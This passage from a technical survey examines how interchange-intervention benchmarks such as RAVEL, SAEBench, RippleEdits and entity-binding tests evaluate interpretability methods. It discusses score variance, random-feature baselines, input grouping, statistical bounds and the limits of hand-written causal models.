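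The two edits look different only if we already regard the three neurons as the real parts of the network. That seems natural in a toy example, but DAS exists because variables in trained networks often don't correspond to single neurons. To show which directions are real parts, we need evidence beyond the edit's effect, such as evidence that different earlier components write to them. The Cause and Isolate scores can't provide this evidence because they depend only on the output. An edit through an inactive pathway could score well on both if it changes the answer about the continent without changing the other answers.

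### How SAEBench turns features into edits

Nobody gives a sparse autoencoder counterfactual labels while it trains, which should make it harder for the method to build an edit that merely produces the right answers. To use an SAE on RAVEL, however, someone has to select the features to swap, and that step can use labels. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, made RAVEL one of eight tests for SAEs. Their version works like this:

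1. Encode the activation at the last token of each entity's name, which gives the features $z_b$ for the base and $z_s$ for the source.
2. Mix the two sets of features with a mask $m$, which has one entry per feature.
3. Decode the mixture and put the result into the base run in place of the original activation.

If $D$ is the matrix of directions that the SAE uses to rebuild an activation and $d$ is a constant vector, the patched activation is

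$$\tilde h=D\big[m\odot z_s+(1-m)\odot z_b\big]+d,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. A mask entry of 1 takes the feature from the source and 0 keeps it from the base.

Gradient descent trains the mask on 7,000 examples. In half of them the target attribute should change, and in the other half another attribute should stay the same. The mask's entries start as gradual blends and end as nearly all-or-nothing choices. This is the multi-task masking method from the first RAVEL comparison, applied to SAE features instead of neurons. Huang and colleagues had used a linear classifier for this step.

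The test uses 3,000 other examples about cities and Nobel laureates, with three attributes for each, and produces a Disentangle score from 0 to 1. As an upper reference point, MDAS scored 0.87 when Karvonen and colleagues trained it jointly with a mask.

SAEBench's test leaves out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, so unlike in MIB, a poor SAE damages the activation even if the mask selects nothing. Karvonen and colleagues tried adding the missing part back, but that often lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02.

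### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well an SAE does on these tests if part of it stays random. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The study used three baselines. A frozen decoder keeps its random decoder vectors throughout training, and a frozen encoder keeps its random encoder vectors. A soft-frozen decoder lets each decoder vector change but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

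The table shows their results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 SAE features, about 160 of which are active at a time. The deviations are over three seeds. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs activations, and 100% means perfect reconstruction.

| SAE | Explained variance | Disentangle score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
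| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.641 ± 0.027 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.554 ± 0.028 |

The paper's headline comparison, 0.73 against 0.72, is for the soft-frozen decoder. SAEs with a completely frozen part did significantly worse. With only three seeds and deviations this large, the soft-frozen version could be several points better or worse than the fully trained one.

An SAE with a soft-frozen decoder is less random than the name suggests, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows each decoder vector to turn by up to 37 degrees, and the encoder trains freely. Fully trained SAEs may achieve most of their performance without their decoder vectors turning much further than this. Korznikov and colleagues found that a tenth of the way through training one ordinary SAE, most decoder vectors were still close to their starting directions, but the explained variance had already reached 82%, compared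 with 86% at the end of training.

Still, the limit prevents single features from matching particular directions in the network. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance of a given direction being within reach of at least one of the 73,728 decoder vectors is below 10⁻³¹⁵. If the soft-frozen features separate the country from the language, they must do so in combination.

The mask makes this possible because it can swap many features at once. Their random parts then tend to cancel out, while any learned part they share adds up. The whole swap could follow a useful direction even though no single feature does. Korznikov and colleagues reply that this would still be a problem, because researchers usually label and edit SAE features one at a time.

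They repeated the comparison at layer 19 of the same model and at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. All the SAEs, trained or frozen, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. An edit with no effect would score about 0.5, so even the fully trained SAEs barely managed a selective edit, and these results are weak evidence about random features.

### How much the mask contributes

The mask is trained on the same kind of examples that determine the score, so this training probably accounts for some of the success. The mask has 73,728 adjustable entries, more than ten for each of SAEBench's 7,000 training examples, although only the entries for features active on some entity's name can affect the score. In MIB, a trained mask did about as well with plain neurons as with SAE features, even though nobody had trained the neurons to separate concepts.

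Training a mask doesn't produce a high score for every set of features, however. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SAEBench's version of RAVEL on two deliberately broken SAEs, training a separate mask for each. One had random weights, with a threshold that kept the usual number of features active. The other had a trained encoder but shuffled decoder vectors, so each feature added the wrong direction. They scored 0.291 and 0.290, compared with 0.697 for the intact SAE.

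These low scores don't measure how well a mask works on random features, because the broken SAEs presumably failed at reconstruction too. SAEBench leaves out whatever part of the activation an SAE fails to reconstruct, so the language model would have received a badly damaged vector whichever features the mask selected. That would also explain why the broken SAEs scored so far below the roughly 0.5 that an edit with no effect gets.

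Reconstruction can't fully explain Korznikov and colleagues' results, though. The frozen decoder explained more variance than the frozen encoder but had a lower Disentangle score. When they tightened the soft-frozen limit from 0.8 to 0.95, explained variance fell from 78.5% to 69.1%, while the Disentangle score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681.

A cleaner control would use random features, add back the missing part of the activation, and train the mask as usual. Any score well above 0.5 would then be due to the mask's choice among random directions. Without that control, the results support only the narrower conclusion that a trained mask can get a good Disentangle score from features that individually match nothing in particular, as long as the SAE as a whole reconstructs activations well. A high score therefore isn't evidence that any single feature stands for a country or a language.

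### A steady average of two unsteady scores

Chanin also measured how much the scores change when one repeats the test. He ran it five times on the same SAE, with 65,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and changed only the random seed. An appendix to the paper describes "disentangle" as the score for the untouched attributes and "isolation" as the combination of both. The numbers show that it is the other way around, because 0.706 is the average of 0.676 and 0.736. With the names used as in RAVEL, the results were:

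| Score | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 0.676 | 0.019 |
| Isolate | 0.736 | 0.018 |
| Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 |

The Disentangle score is much steadier than averaging alone would make it. If Cause and Isolate varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. The general formula for the variance of the average is

$$\sigma_D^2=\tfrac14\big(\sigma_C^2+\sigma_I^2+2\rho\,\sigma_C\sigma_I\big),$$

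where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores. Chanin's numbers imply a correlation of about −0.99. For a smaller SAE with 16,000 features, the deviations were 0.008, 0.011 and 0.003, which imply about −0.85.

Whenever a run had a higher Cause score, its Isolate score was lower by nearly the same amount, probably because the mask swaps slightly more in some runs than in others. By the earlier arithmetic for trivial edits, such shifts can leave the Disentangle score unchanged.

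The Disentangle score's steadiness makes it convenient for comparing two SAEs. Chanin estimates that with one run per SAE, a difference in Disentangle scores is reliable if it is at least about 0.004, while a difference in Cause scores must be at least about 0.075. But a researcher who wants to know what an edit did needs the separate Cause and Isolate scores, averaged over several runs.

### Retraining the autoencoder

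Repeating the test on one SAE doesn't show whether a result would hold if the SAE were retrained. Chanin therefore trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested groups of features, with three seeds each. The variants differed only in how many groups each training step used. He then split the variation in each score into parts due to the variant, the training seed, and fluctuation between snapshots of the same training run.

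| Score | Variant | Training seed | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 2% | 17% | 81% |
| Isolate | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Disentangle | 25% | 26% | 49% |

Noise alone would put the variant's share above 20% less than once in a thousand times, so the Disentangle score does pick up a real difference between the variants. The Cause score shows no sign of one. A different variant had the best Cause score for each of the three training seeds. Chanin points out that this would happen about 38% of the time if the winners were random, so he treats it as an illustration and not as separate evidence.

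Even the Disentangle score doesn't reliably identify the best variant. One of the three seeds had a different top-scoring variant from the other two, and the rankings from different seeds had an average correlation of only 0.20. A researcher who trains each variant once could easily report the wrong one as best, even though repeating the test on the same SAEs would give almost identical scores.

### Checking a score against known features

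A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin used artificial activations built from a known list of features, so he could calculate how well each SAE had recovered them. Another SAEBench test, spurious correlation removal, measures how well removing a few features corrects a biased classifier. It performed poorly, giving an SAE that Chanin constructed from the true features a lower score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

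RAVEL can't be checked the same way, because it needs a real language model that answers questions, and nobody has a list of the true features of one. Its Disentangle score does pass weaker checks, since it rises as an SAE trains and collapses when Chanin scrambles the decoder. The score therefore distinguishes a working SAE from a broken one. But it did not distinguish a fully trained decoder from one held close to its random starting point, and more repetitions on the same SAEs would only measure those two scores more precisely.

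## Input-by-input analysis of what the averages hide

An IIA of 70% may come from an alignment that always works on most inputs and never on the rest, or from one that sometimes fails on every input. Pîslar and colleagues find such a score hard to interpret because the analysis could be mostly successful or the causal model completely misleading. Some earlier studies looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap works, but a single failed swap ruled out a set.

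Pîslar and colleagues loosened this rule. They scored each pair of inputs 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many of the two possible swaps worked, and collected inputs for a causal model as long as the average stayed above a chosen level. In one test, they used GPT-2 small fine-tuned on 64 short logic formulas. With no errors allowed, some causal models explained at most half of the formulas, while a combination of two explained 75%. When they lowered the required accuracy to 80%, every model covered every formula, so the differences between the models disappeared.

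### Joining inputs that pass in both directions

*Bucketing the Good Apples*, by Li Puyin, Jiyuan Tan and colleagues, turns this idea into a general method for diagnosing an imperfect alignment:

1. Keep only the inputs that the unedited network answers correctly.
2. Find an alignment, for example with DAS.
3. For every two inputs, make the swap in both directions. Join the two inputs if the network gives the counterfactual label both times.
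4. Look for large groups in which at least 98% of all possible pairs are joined.
5. Train a classifier to predict the group of a new input, and check what the members of each group have in common.

Finding the largest fully joined group takes too long when there are many inputs, so the method looks for a large group that is almost fully joined. It builds a group from each of the ten inputs with the most joins, repeatedly adding whichever input leaves the group most densely joined, until any addition would leave the group with less than 98% of its possible joins. It then removes the largest group found and searches again. After a set number of rounds, it puts all the remaining inputs into one group.

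An invented example shows what this adds to an average. Paris, Rome, Berlin, Tokyo, Seoul and Hanoi have six different languages and form 15 pairs. Suppose two features (subspaces that are supposed to hold the language) each work on six of these pairs, in both directions, and fail on the other nine. Both have an IIA of 40%.

Feature A works on every pair among Paris, Rome, Berlin and Tokyo, and fails whenever Seoul or Hanoi is involved. Feature B works on every pair within Europe and every pair within Asia, but never between the continents. The IIA then depends on the pairs in the test:

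| Pairs tested | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 40% | 40% |
| Both cities in Europe (3 pairs) | 100% | 100% |
| Both cities in Asia (3 pairs) | 0% | 100% |
| One city on each continent (9 pairs) | 33% | 0% |

Feature A fails on two particular cities. Feature B seems to miss something that differs between the continents, and a better causal model might need a variable for it. The failures could also have no pattern. For example, if each city were joined only to its two neighbors in a ring, the IIA would still be 40%, but no three cities would all be joined to one another.

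### Recovering the missing variables of a formula

Li, Tan and colleagues first tried the method on a task where they knew which variables to expect. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to read six tokens and output the truth value of

$$o_5=(o_1\land o_2)\lor o_3.$$

Here $o_1$ is true if the third and fifth tokens differ, $o_2$ if the first and sixth differ, and $o_3$ if the second and fourth are the same. The network was right 99.7% of the time. It could have used an equivalent formula, $(o_1\lor o_3)\land(o_2\lor o_3)$, so its answers alone don't show which one it computes.

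The researchers deliberately began with a causal model that had only the output variable, $o_5$. DAS found a nearly perfect alignment at the end of the prompt and a weaker one, with an IIA of about 78%, at an earlier token in layer 7. When they grouped the inputs by their joins at the earlier token, they got one group where "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was false and another where it was true. Swaps mostly worked within each group and mostly failed between them.

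This is what one would expect if the earlier token carries only $o_3$. Write $o_4$ for "$o_1$ and $o_2$". A swap of $o_3$ then gives the wrong output only if $o_3$ is false in the source and the two inputs differ in $o_4$. If the three comparisons are independent and each is true half the time, that happens in

$$\tfrac12\times\big(2\times\tfrac14\times\tfrac34\big)=\tfrac{3}{16}$$

of the swaps, so the IIA should be about 81%, close to the measured 78%.

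The group where $o_4$ is false is more informative, because the answer then depends on $o_3$ and many swaps have to change the output. When $o_4$ is true, the answer is always True, so an edit that did nothing would also pass.

The researchers then added $o_4$ to the causal model and repeated the analysis. DAS again found a nearly perfect alignment for $o_4$ in layer 7 and a weaker one in layer 5. Grouping the inputs by the weaker alignment produced a group in which $o_1$ was always false, which suggested splitting $o_4$ into $o_1$ and $o_2$. They concluded that the network uses the intended formula and not the equivalent one.

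The method needed human help to find these variables. Somebody had to notice that $o_4$ separated the groups, which is much easier with a list of candidates. Two classifiers predicted the groups. One took the truth values of $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ as its input. The other took sparse autoencoder features from the network, and its predictions largely matched the first one's, which is better evidence that the division exists inside the network. Li, Tan and colleagues describe the method as a structured search within a task that a person has already specified.

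### A language feature that rarely changes the language

The method exposed a failure on RAVEL. Li, Tan and colleagues used MDAS, which trains for both Cause and Isolate, to find a feature for the language spoken in a city in Llama-3.1-8B. They edited layer 14 at the last token of the city's name. The base and source inputs differed only in the city, as in "People in San Francisco speak" and "People in Paris speak".

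On held-out data, the IIA was only 14.3%. About 10% of the pairs were joined. The search found one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. The remaining cities formed a group with a very low IIA. When the researchers allowed fewer groups, the English-speaking cities split off first and the Spanish-speaking cities second.

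They think MDAS isolated the language from the other attributes only by losing most of the information about the language. They argue that the feature still distinguishes a few large language groups but can't reliably turn one language into another.

The 98% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the search accepts only groups with at least 98% of their pairs joined. The search does identify which cities belong to the group.

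Shared language is also a simple explanation for which cities group together. If both cities are English-speaking, the correct answer after the swap is still "English". The unedited network already gives that answer, because the researchers kept only facts it got right. An edit with no effect would therefore join every pair of cities that share a language, and the largest groups would be cities that share the most common languages. Huang and colleagues list English and Spanish first among the most frequent languages of RAVEL's cities. If a quarter of the test cities were English-speaking and a fifth were Spanish-speaking, pairs that share one of these two languages would make up about 10% of all pairs ($0.25^2+0.20^2$).

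So neither the groups nor the classifier shows that the feature distinguishes English from Spanish. The classifier predicted a city's group with 90% accuracy, but it used sparse autoencoder features of the whole activation, which contains much more than the MDAS feature. Building the same groups without any edit would be a useful control.

Some evidence suggests that the feature has an effect. An edit that did nothing would pass in both directions or in neither, so its IIA would equal the share of joined pairs. The measured IIA is about four points higher. If both figures describe the same pairs, roughly 9% of pairs passed in one direction only, and those must include swaps that changed the language.

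### What the 14.3% counts

The paper describes the 14.3% as a held-out IIA. It doesn't give the number of edits or separate Cause and Isolate scores, so readers have to infer which of the two the figure resembles.

The 14.3% is probably the share of language questions answered correctly after the swap, which would make it close to a Cause score. It is probably not a pooled score over all attributes. If the test had the same mix as training, with five questions about the language for every one about another attribute, an edit that changed neither the language nor the other attributes would already score 16.7%.

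Huang and colleagues' results for the language feature in Llama2-7B, in percent, show the same kind of tradeoff:

| Method and test | Cause | Isolate |
|---|---|---|
| DAS, new cities | 74.0 | 36.3 |
| MDAS, new cities | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| DAS, new templates | 54.0 | 27.7 |
| MDAS, new templates | 20.0 | 90.3 |

With new templates, editing the MDAS feature left the other attributes unchanged 90.3% of the time but produced the right language only 20.0% of the time. This supports the claim that MDAS can gain isolation by giving up much of its effect on the target. The loss doesn't show in the Disentangle score, which rises from 40.9% for DAS to 55.2% for MDAS. The gap between the 20.0% and the 14.3% isn't good evidence of a difference between the two networks, because Huang and colleagues edited a different layer and many of their source inputs were Wikipedia sentences or questions about other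 attributes.

A better result than 14.3% is also possible with Llama-3.1-8B. MIB reported a pooled IIA of 70% for a language feature in that model. Half of the questions were about the language, so even if the feature never disturbed another attribute, it must have given the right language at least 40% of the time. The task was easier, because the feature had to preserve only two other attributes and could use the best layer at either of two tokens. Still, the collapse seems specific to one trained feature in one setting, and a different search might avoid it.

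### A different distribution is a different claim

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats every score of this kind as an average over two distributions that the researcher chooses. One is the distribution of inputs, $\mathcal{D}$, and the other is the distribution of interventions, $\Pi$. If $Y(x,i)$ is 1 when intervention $i$ on input $x$ gives the right output and 0 otherwise, the score estimates

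$$\theta=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;i\sim\Pi}\big[Y(x,i)\big].$$

Changing either distribution changes $\theta$, even if the network and the alignment stay the same.

Asiaee demonstrated this with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. He replaced a layer of 512 units with simplified versions that had 256, then tested whether each simplified network still matched the original after a swap. In every test, each remaining unit had a fixed probability of taking its value from another image. The table gives the share of tests in which the two networks agreed:

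| How the layer was simplified | Swap probability 0.1 | Swap probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Merging units with learned formulas | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Removing the units that vary least | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Removing units at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

The merged network is a nearly perfect substitute under small disturbances but a poor one under large ones. Reporting "98.4% faithful" by itself would omit that the figure holds only under small disturbances.

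The same applies to the language feature. Suppose it passes 98% of swaps between cities with the same language and 5% of swaps between cities with different languages. If 10% of the test pairs share a language, the IIA is

$$0.10\times98\%+0.90\times5\%=14.3\%.$$

The 5% is chosen to match the reported score. With the same two rates, the score would be 51.5% on a test where half the pairs share a language and 5% on a test where none do. The last test is the relevant one for finding out whether the feature can change a city's language.

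### How precise a score is

Once the distributions are fixed, the number of edits determines how far the measured score may be from $\theta$. Asiaee uses a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality. For $n$ edits drawn independently, the measured score is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true average with probability at least $1-\delta$. The merged network's 55.9% came from 5,000 tests. For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05, so the margin is $\sqrt{\ln(40)/10{,}000}$, or about 1.9 percentage points. The interval runs from 54.0% to 57.8%. A margin of one point would take about 18,400 tests.

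This calculation assumes that the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. A researcher who keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good is more likely to be misled. Asiaee's simplest correction allows for unlimited checking and widens the margin to 4.6 points. A less conservative correction, which adjusts to how much the results vary, needed 93 tests at a swap probability of 0.1 to establish that the merged network agreed with the original at least 90% of the time. The simplest correction needed 1,219.

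Picking the best of several candidates also inflates a score. If a researcher tries 32 layers and reports the highest score, one remedy is to divide $\delta$ by 32. With 5,000 edits per layer fixed in advance, this widens the margin from 1.9 to 2.7 points.

A researcher who has found a weak group of inputs will probably want to test more of them. The plain average then overstates how often the alignment fails on the original distribution. Asiaee corrects this by weighting each result by the probability of that intervention under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. The weighted average still describes the original distribution, but this approach doesn't necessarily reduce the number of tests needed. In one comparison, confirming a score of at least 90% took a median of 3,800 tests when sampling was adjusted based on earlier failures, and 1,217 with ordinary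 random sampling.

The grouping method tests every pair, so its edits are not independent. With 100 cities there are 9,900 possible swaps, and the formula would give a margin of 1.4 points. But each city appears in 198 of those swaps, so one unusual city affects many results. The same 100 cities form only 50 pairs without overlap, and testing one swap from each would give a margin of 19 points. The real uncertainty about cities outside the test may be much closer to 19 points than to 1.4.

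## What a hand-written causal model leaves out of natural text

Running more tests makes a score more precise, but it can't correct errors in the labels the score is based on. For RAVEL, people decided in advance which facts about a city to test, what their true values are, and that no attribute depends on another, but these choices are much less clear-cut for ordinary text.

### Two causal models of Paris

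Here are two ways to write a causal model of the same three attributes:

```
Independent attributes
country    = the country of the entity
continent  = the continent of the entity
language   = the language of the entity

Dependent attributes
country    = the country of the entity
continent  = the continent of that country
language   = the main language of that country
```

Without an edit, both give the same answers about Paris and Tokyo. They also agree after an edit to the continent or the language, because no other variable depends on those two. They disagree when Paris gets Tokyo's country:

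| Question about Paris | Independent | Dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Japan | Japan |
| Continent | Europe | Asia |
| Language | French | Japanese |

Suppose a network answers "Japan", "Asia" and "Japanese" after the edit. Under the independent labels, the edit has a Cause score of 100% and an Isolate score of 0%, but under the dependent labels all three answers are right. If the network answers "Japan", "Europe" and "French" instead, both scores are 100% under the independent labels, while only "Japan" is right under the dependent labels.

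RAVEL's labels treat an entity's attributes as independent. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether related facts change along with an edited one. It covers knowledge editing, which gives a model a new fact, usually by permanently changing its weights. If an edit moves Rome from Italy to France, they expect the language spoken in Rome and the country of the Colosseum to change too. RAVEL's Isolate score would penalize the change of language.

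RippleEdits rewards only some changes, however. For each of 54 relations, Cohen and colleagues listed by hand the other relations that depend on it, with a logical rule for working out the new value. Changing someone's mother, for example, should change their siblings, aunts and uncles. Facts outside the list should stay the same. The benchmark therefore has its own version of Isolate, but it separates consequences from side effects differently.

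Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods that change the weights of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The edited models correctly answered only 27% to 39% of questions about logical consequences and 34% to 39% of questions about facts that should have stayed the same. *ChainEdit* (2025), which describes a later editing method built on logical rules, still calls logical consequences the most challenging category.

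Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than a method that changes the model's weights. For edits to randomly chosen facts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the prompt gave 71% accuracy on consequences and 70% on unrelated facts. The weight-changing method gave 54% and 39%. So a model can sometimes draw the consequences of a fact it reads, even when editing its weights doesn't produce them.

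### Which standard fits a test of representation?

Knowledge editing aims to produce a model that can use the new fact, so it makes sense to require an edit to carry through to the fact's consequences. A test of what a model represents has a different goal, and the right standard for it depends on how the network gets the continent. The independent model is correct if the network looks up the continent directly from the city's name, and the dependent model is correct if later layers work it out from the country.

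The answer may also change with depth. Llama2-7B may already have looked up the continent of Paris by layer 16. Changing the country at that layer would then not affect the continent, even if the network can work out continents from countries in earlier layers.

The results on Llama2-7B favor the independent model for country and continent. Editing the subspace that MDAS found usually changed an unfamiliar city's country and mostly left its continent unchanged. That would be hard to do if the layers above the edit derived one attribute from the other.

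Country and language are less clear, since no method in that comparison could separate them. Huang and colleagues describe the side effects as "seemingly unavoidable ripple effects" and cite RippleEdits. But the side effects went in both directions, while in the dependent model above only a change of country affects the other attribute, so neither causal model describes this pair well.

A more careful test could score the same outputs against both sets of labels. Even then, "Japan, Asia, Japanese" is ambiguous, because a full swap of Paris for Tokyo would also produce it. One could try to resolve this by changing the country at one layer and restoring the base city's continent at a later one. If the network derived the continent from the country, the answers should become "Japan" and "Europe". If one shared representation carries both facts, restoring the continent should also change the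 country back to France.

### Edits without a single right consequence

The independent labels have the practical advantage of always existing. With dependent attributes, some questions have no definite answer. For example, placing Paris in Japan doesn't determine its latitude closely enough, because Japan spans more than 20 degrees and RAVEL accepts an error of at most two. It does determine the time zone, since Japan has only one, but placing Paris in the United States would not.

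Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, trace this difficulty to the old philosophical problem of how to revise one's beliefs. Suppose a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They might both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and it isn't obvious what probability an edited model should assign to each possibility. The same problem arises with more ordinary edits. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the new address could be any of many places.

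RippleEdits has the same problem. In one of its examples, Prince gets a new brother, and Prince's mother is supposed to stay the same. Another of its rules requires siblings to have the same mother. To satisfy both, one has to change the brother's mother to Prince's, although one could just as well change Prince's mother to match the brother's.

Other consequences are a matter of degree. In an example from Hase and colleagues, learning that an animal is a vertebrate should change one's estimate of how likely it is to be venomous, but annotators would struggle to agree on how much. The right amount also depends on the model's existing beliefs about animals, which may differ from the annotators'.

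Hase and colleagues could calculate exact answers only for a restricted, artificial dataset. They generated noisy sentences from facts in Wikidata, a public database, and trained a language model on them from scratch. They then fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to calculate the probability that each related fact should have after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from these. As in Othello, the labels were trustworthy because the researchers controlled everything the network could learn about.

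### An edit to an ordinary paragraph

RAVEL's labels also depend on a closed list of attributes. To see what falls outside it, take a short invented passage:

> Claire's train reached Paris at nine. She paid for a coffee with a ten-euro note and walked along the Seine to her sister's apartment, where the radio was on.

Suppose a researcher swaps in Tokyo's country at the word "Paris" and lets the model continue the story. The next few sentences might mention any of these details:

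| Detail | RAVEL's label | What a reader might expect |
|---|---|---|
| Language on the radio | French | French or Japanese |
| Money in Claire's purse | none | euros or yen |
| River near the apartment | none | the Seine, since the text names it |
| The sister's name | none | a French name, a Japanese name or neither |
| Claire's mood | none | no change |

Only the language has a label, and that label depends on the assumption that the attributes are independent. The edit also leaves other clues in the passage unchanged. The words "euro" and "Seine" come after "Paris", so the model can use them to continue with a story set in France. One could call that either a failed edit or a sensible reading of the rest of the paragraph.

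RAVEL's short questions avoid these problems, but an Isolate score for cities covers only five other attributes. RippleEdits tests more facts per edit, between 19 and 27 on average, but only facts within two steps of the edited one in a database. Cohen and colleagues note that changing France's capital shouldn't affect the population of Poland, and that RippleEdits doesn't check this. They think such a check is hard to build because it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

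It is difficult even to see what an edit did to a paragraph, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Two continuations may differ because of the edit or because of chance. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes a way to separate the two. One infers random values that would have led the unedited model to the original sentence, then runs the edited model with the same values. Any change in the sentence is then due to the edit. Tests with this technique showed that several common interventions had considerable unwanted side effects.

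The technique can show what changed, but people still need some standard for deciding which changes were mistakes. One option is to ask human raters. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) describes ratings of whole passages on five points:

- whether the passage reflects the edit
- whether it still agrees with facts that were true before
- whether passages contradict themselves or each other
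- whether they stay on topic
- how natural they sound

The first two points resemble Cause and Isolate. The point about contradictions has no counterpart in RAVEL and could conflict with it. A passage that put Paris in Japan, in Europe, with a French-speaking population would match all of RAVEL's labels, but a rater might well object to the contradiction.

Human ratings can cover details that nobody listed beforehand, but they don't specify a particular output, so they can't replace the counterfactual labels that DAS needs for training. Producing those labels would require an algorithm for continuing the story. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, say that writing a symbolic algorithm for next-word prediction from start to finish is difficult. It is probably harder than that suggests, because an algorithm that worked on arbitrary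 text would itself be a language model.

### What the filter for correct answers removes

Even for short questions, the benchmarks filter out most or all of the examples the network gets wrong. Huang and colleagues did this to study why models succeed and to avoid considering how different methods handle wrong answers.

Without the filter, a successful transfer could count as a failure. Suppose a network completes "Quito is in" with "Peru", although Quito is in Ecuador. A researcher then uses Quito as the source and swaps its country into Paris. If the subspace holds whatever the network uses for Quito's country, the output might be "Peru", but a label from a table of facts would be "Ecuador".

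But the filter also removes the examples on which an interchange intervention could help show where the network made its mistake. The network might have the wrong country in the subspace, in which case the swap should turn Paris's country into Peru. It might instead have the right country there and make a mistake in a later layer, and then the swap might produce Ecuador.

Some of the removed answers may not be mistakes. French and Dutch are both official languages of Brussels. If the table lists only one of them, a network that gives the other is marked wrong, and the benchmark may drop the city.

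How much the filter removes depends on the network. MIB requires the network to answer both inputs correctly. Llama-3.1 8B has an accuracy of 66.5%, so about 44% of question pairs would pass the filter if its errors were independent. RippleEdits similarly counts a test question only if the model could answer it before the edit. For recently added facts, 29% of the questions remained for GPT-2 and 55% for GPT-3. For facts about popular subjects, the shares were 71% and 94%.

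Filtered scores therefore describe the facts that each network recalls more reliably, and these facts differ between networks. Well-known cities may also be easier to edit cleanly, because their attributes appear in many combinations in the training data, but nobody can check this on cities that the filter removed. Muratore and Mathis avoid the filter by using the unedited network's own answers, including its errors, as the expected answers.

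### When the algorithm is incomplete

Besides problems with the facts, the algorithm itself can be too simple, and a short test may not reveal this. This happened with entity binding, the way a network keeps track of what belongs with what in a text. For example, after "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model can answer "Who loves pie?" with "Ann".

Earlier studies had mostly concluded that models do this by position. If the question is about the second pair, the network registers that position and retrieves the person from it. The evidence was strong for lists of two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested this explanation on lists of 20 pairs and added two alternatives. In a lexical mechanism, the network looks for whatever is paired with the word in the question. In a reflexive mechanism, it has already found the answer's place in the text and follows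 a pointer to it.

They designed pairs of inputs for which each mechanism predicts a different answer:

| Input | Text | Question | Answer without an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Source | Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

They then replaced the activation at the last token of the base input with the one from the source input. If the new activation carries a position, the model should answer "jam", from the second pair in the base text. If it carries the word "Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it carries a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie".

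A pointer to "pie" is easy to confuse with the answer "pie" itself. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source text so that its answer was "cod", a word that appeared nowhere in the base text. When they edited the same layer as before, the model did not answer "cod", which is what one would expect if the activation held a pointer, because the base text had no "cod" to point to. When they edited the next layer, the model did answer "cod", so the activation there evidently carried the answer itself.

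In lists of 20 groups, position almost completely determined the model's answer at the beginning and end, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the rest were entities from nearby groups, as if the network represented the position only approximately.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined all three mechanisms in one causal model. It gives the entity in group $i$ the score

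$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbb 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbb 1\{i=i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. $\mathcal N$ is a bell curve centered on $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ depends on the position in the list. The researchers wrote this formula by hand but learned the weights $w$ and the width from interventions on Gemma-2 2B.

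They compared the predicted probabilities with the network's on combinations of positions not used for fitting. A similarity of 1 means the two distributions are identical. Each group contained three entities, and the question could ask for any of them.

| Causal model | Asks for first entity | Asks for second | Asks for third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
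| Approximate position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

On average, exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability. Position still matters, but much of the failure comes from treating it as exact, since approximate position did far better without either of the other mechanisms.

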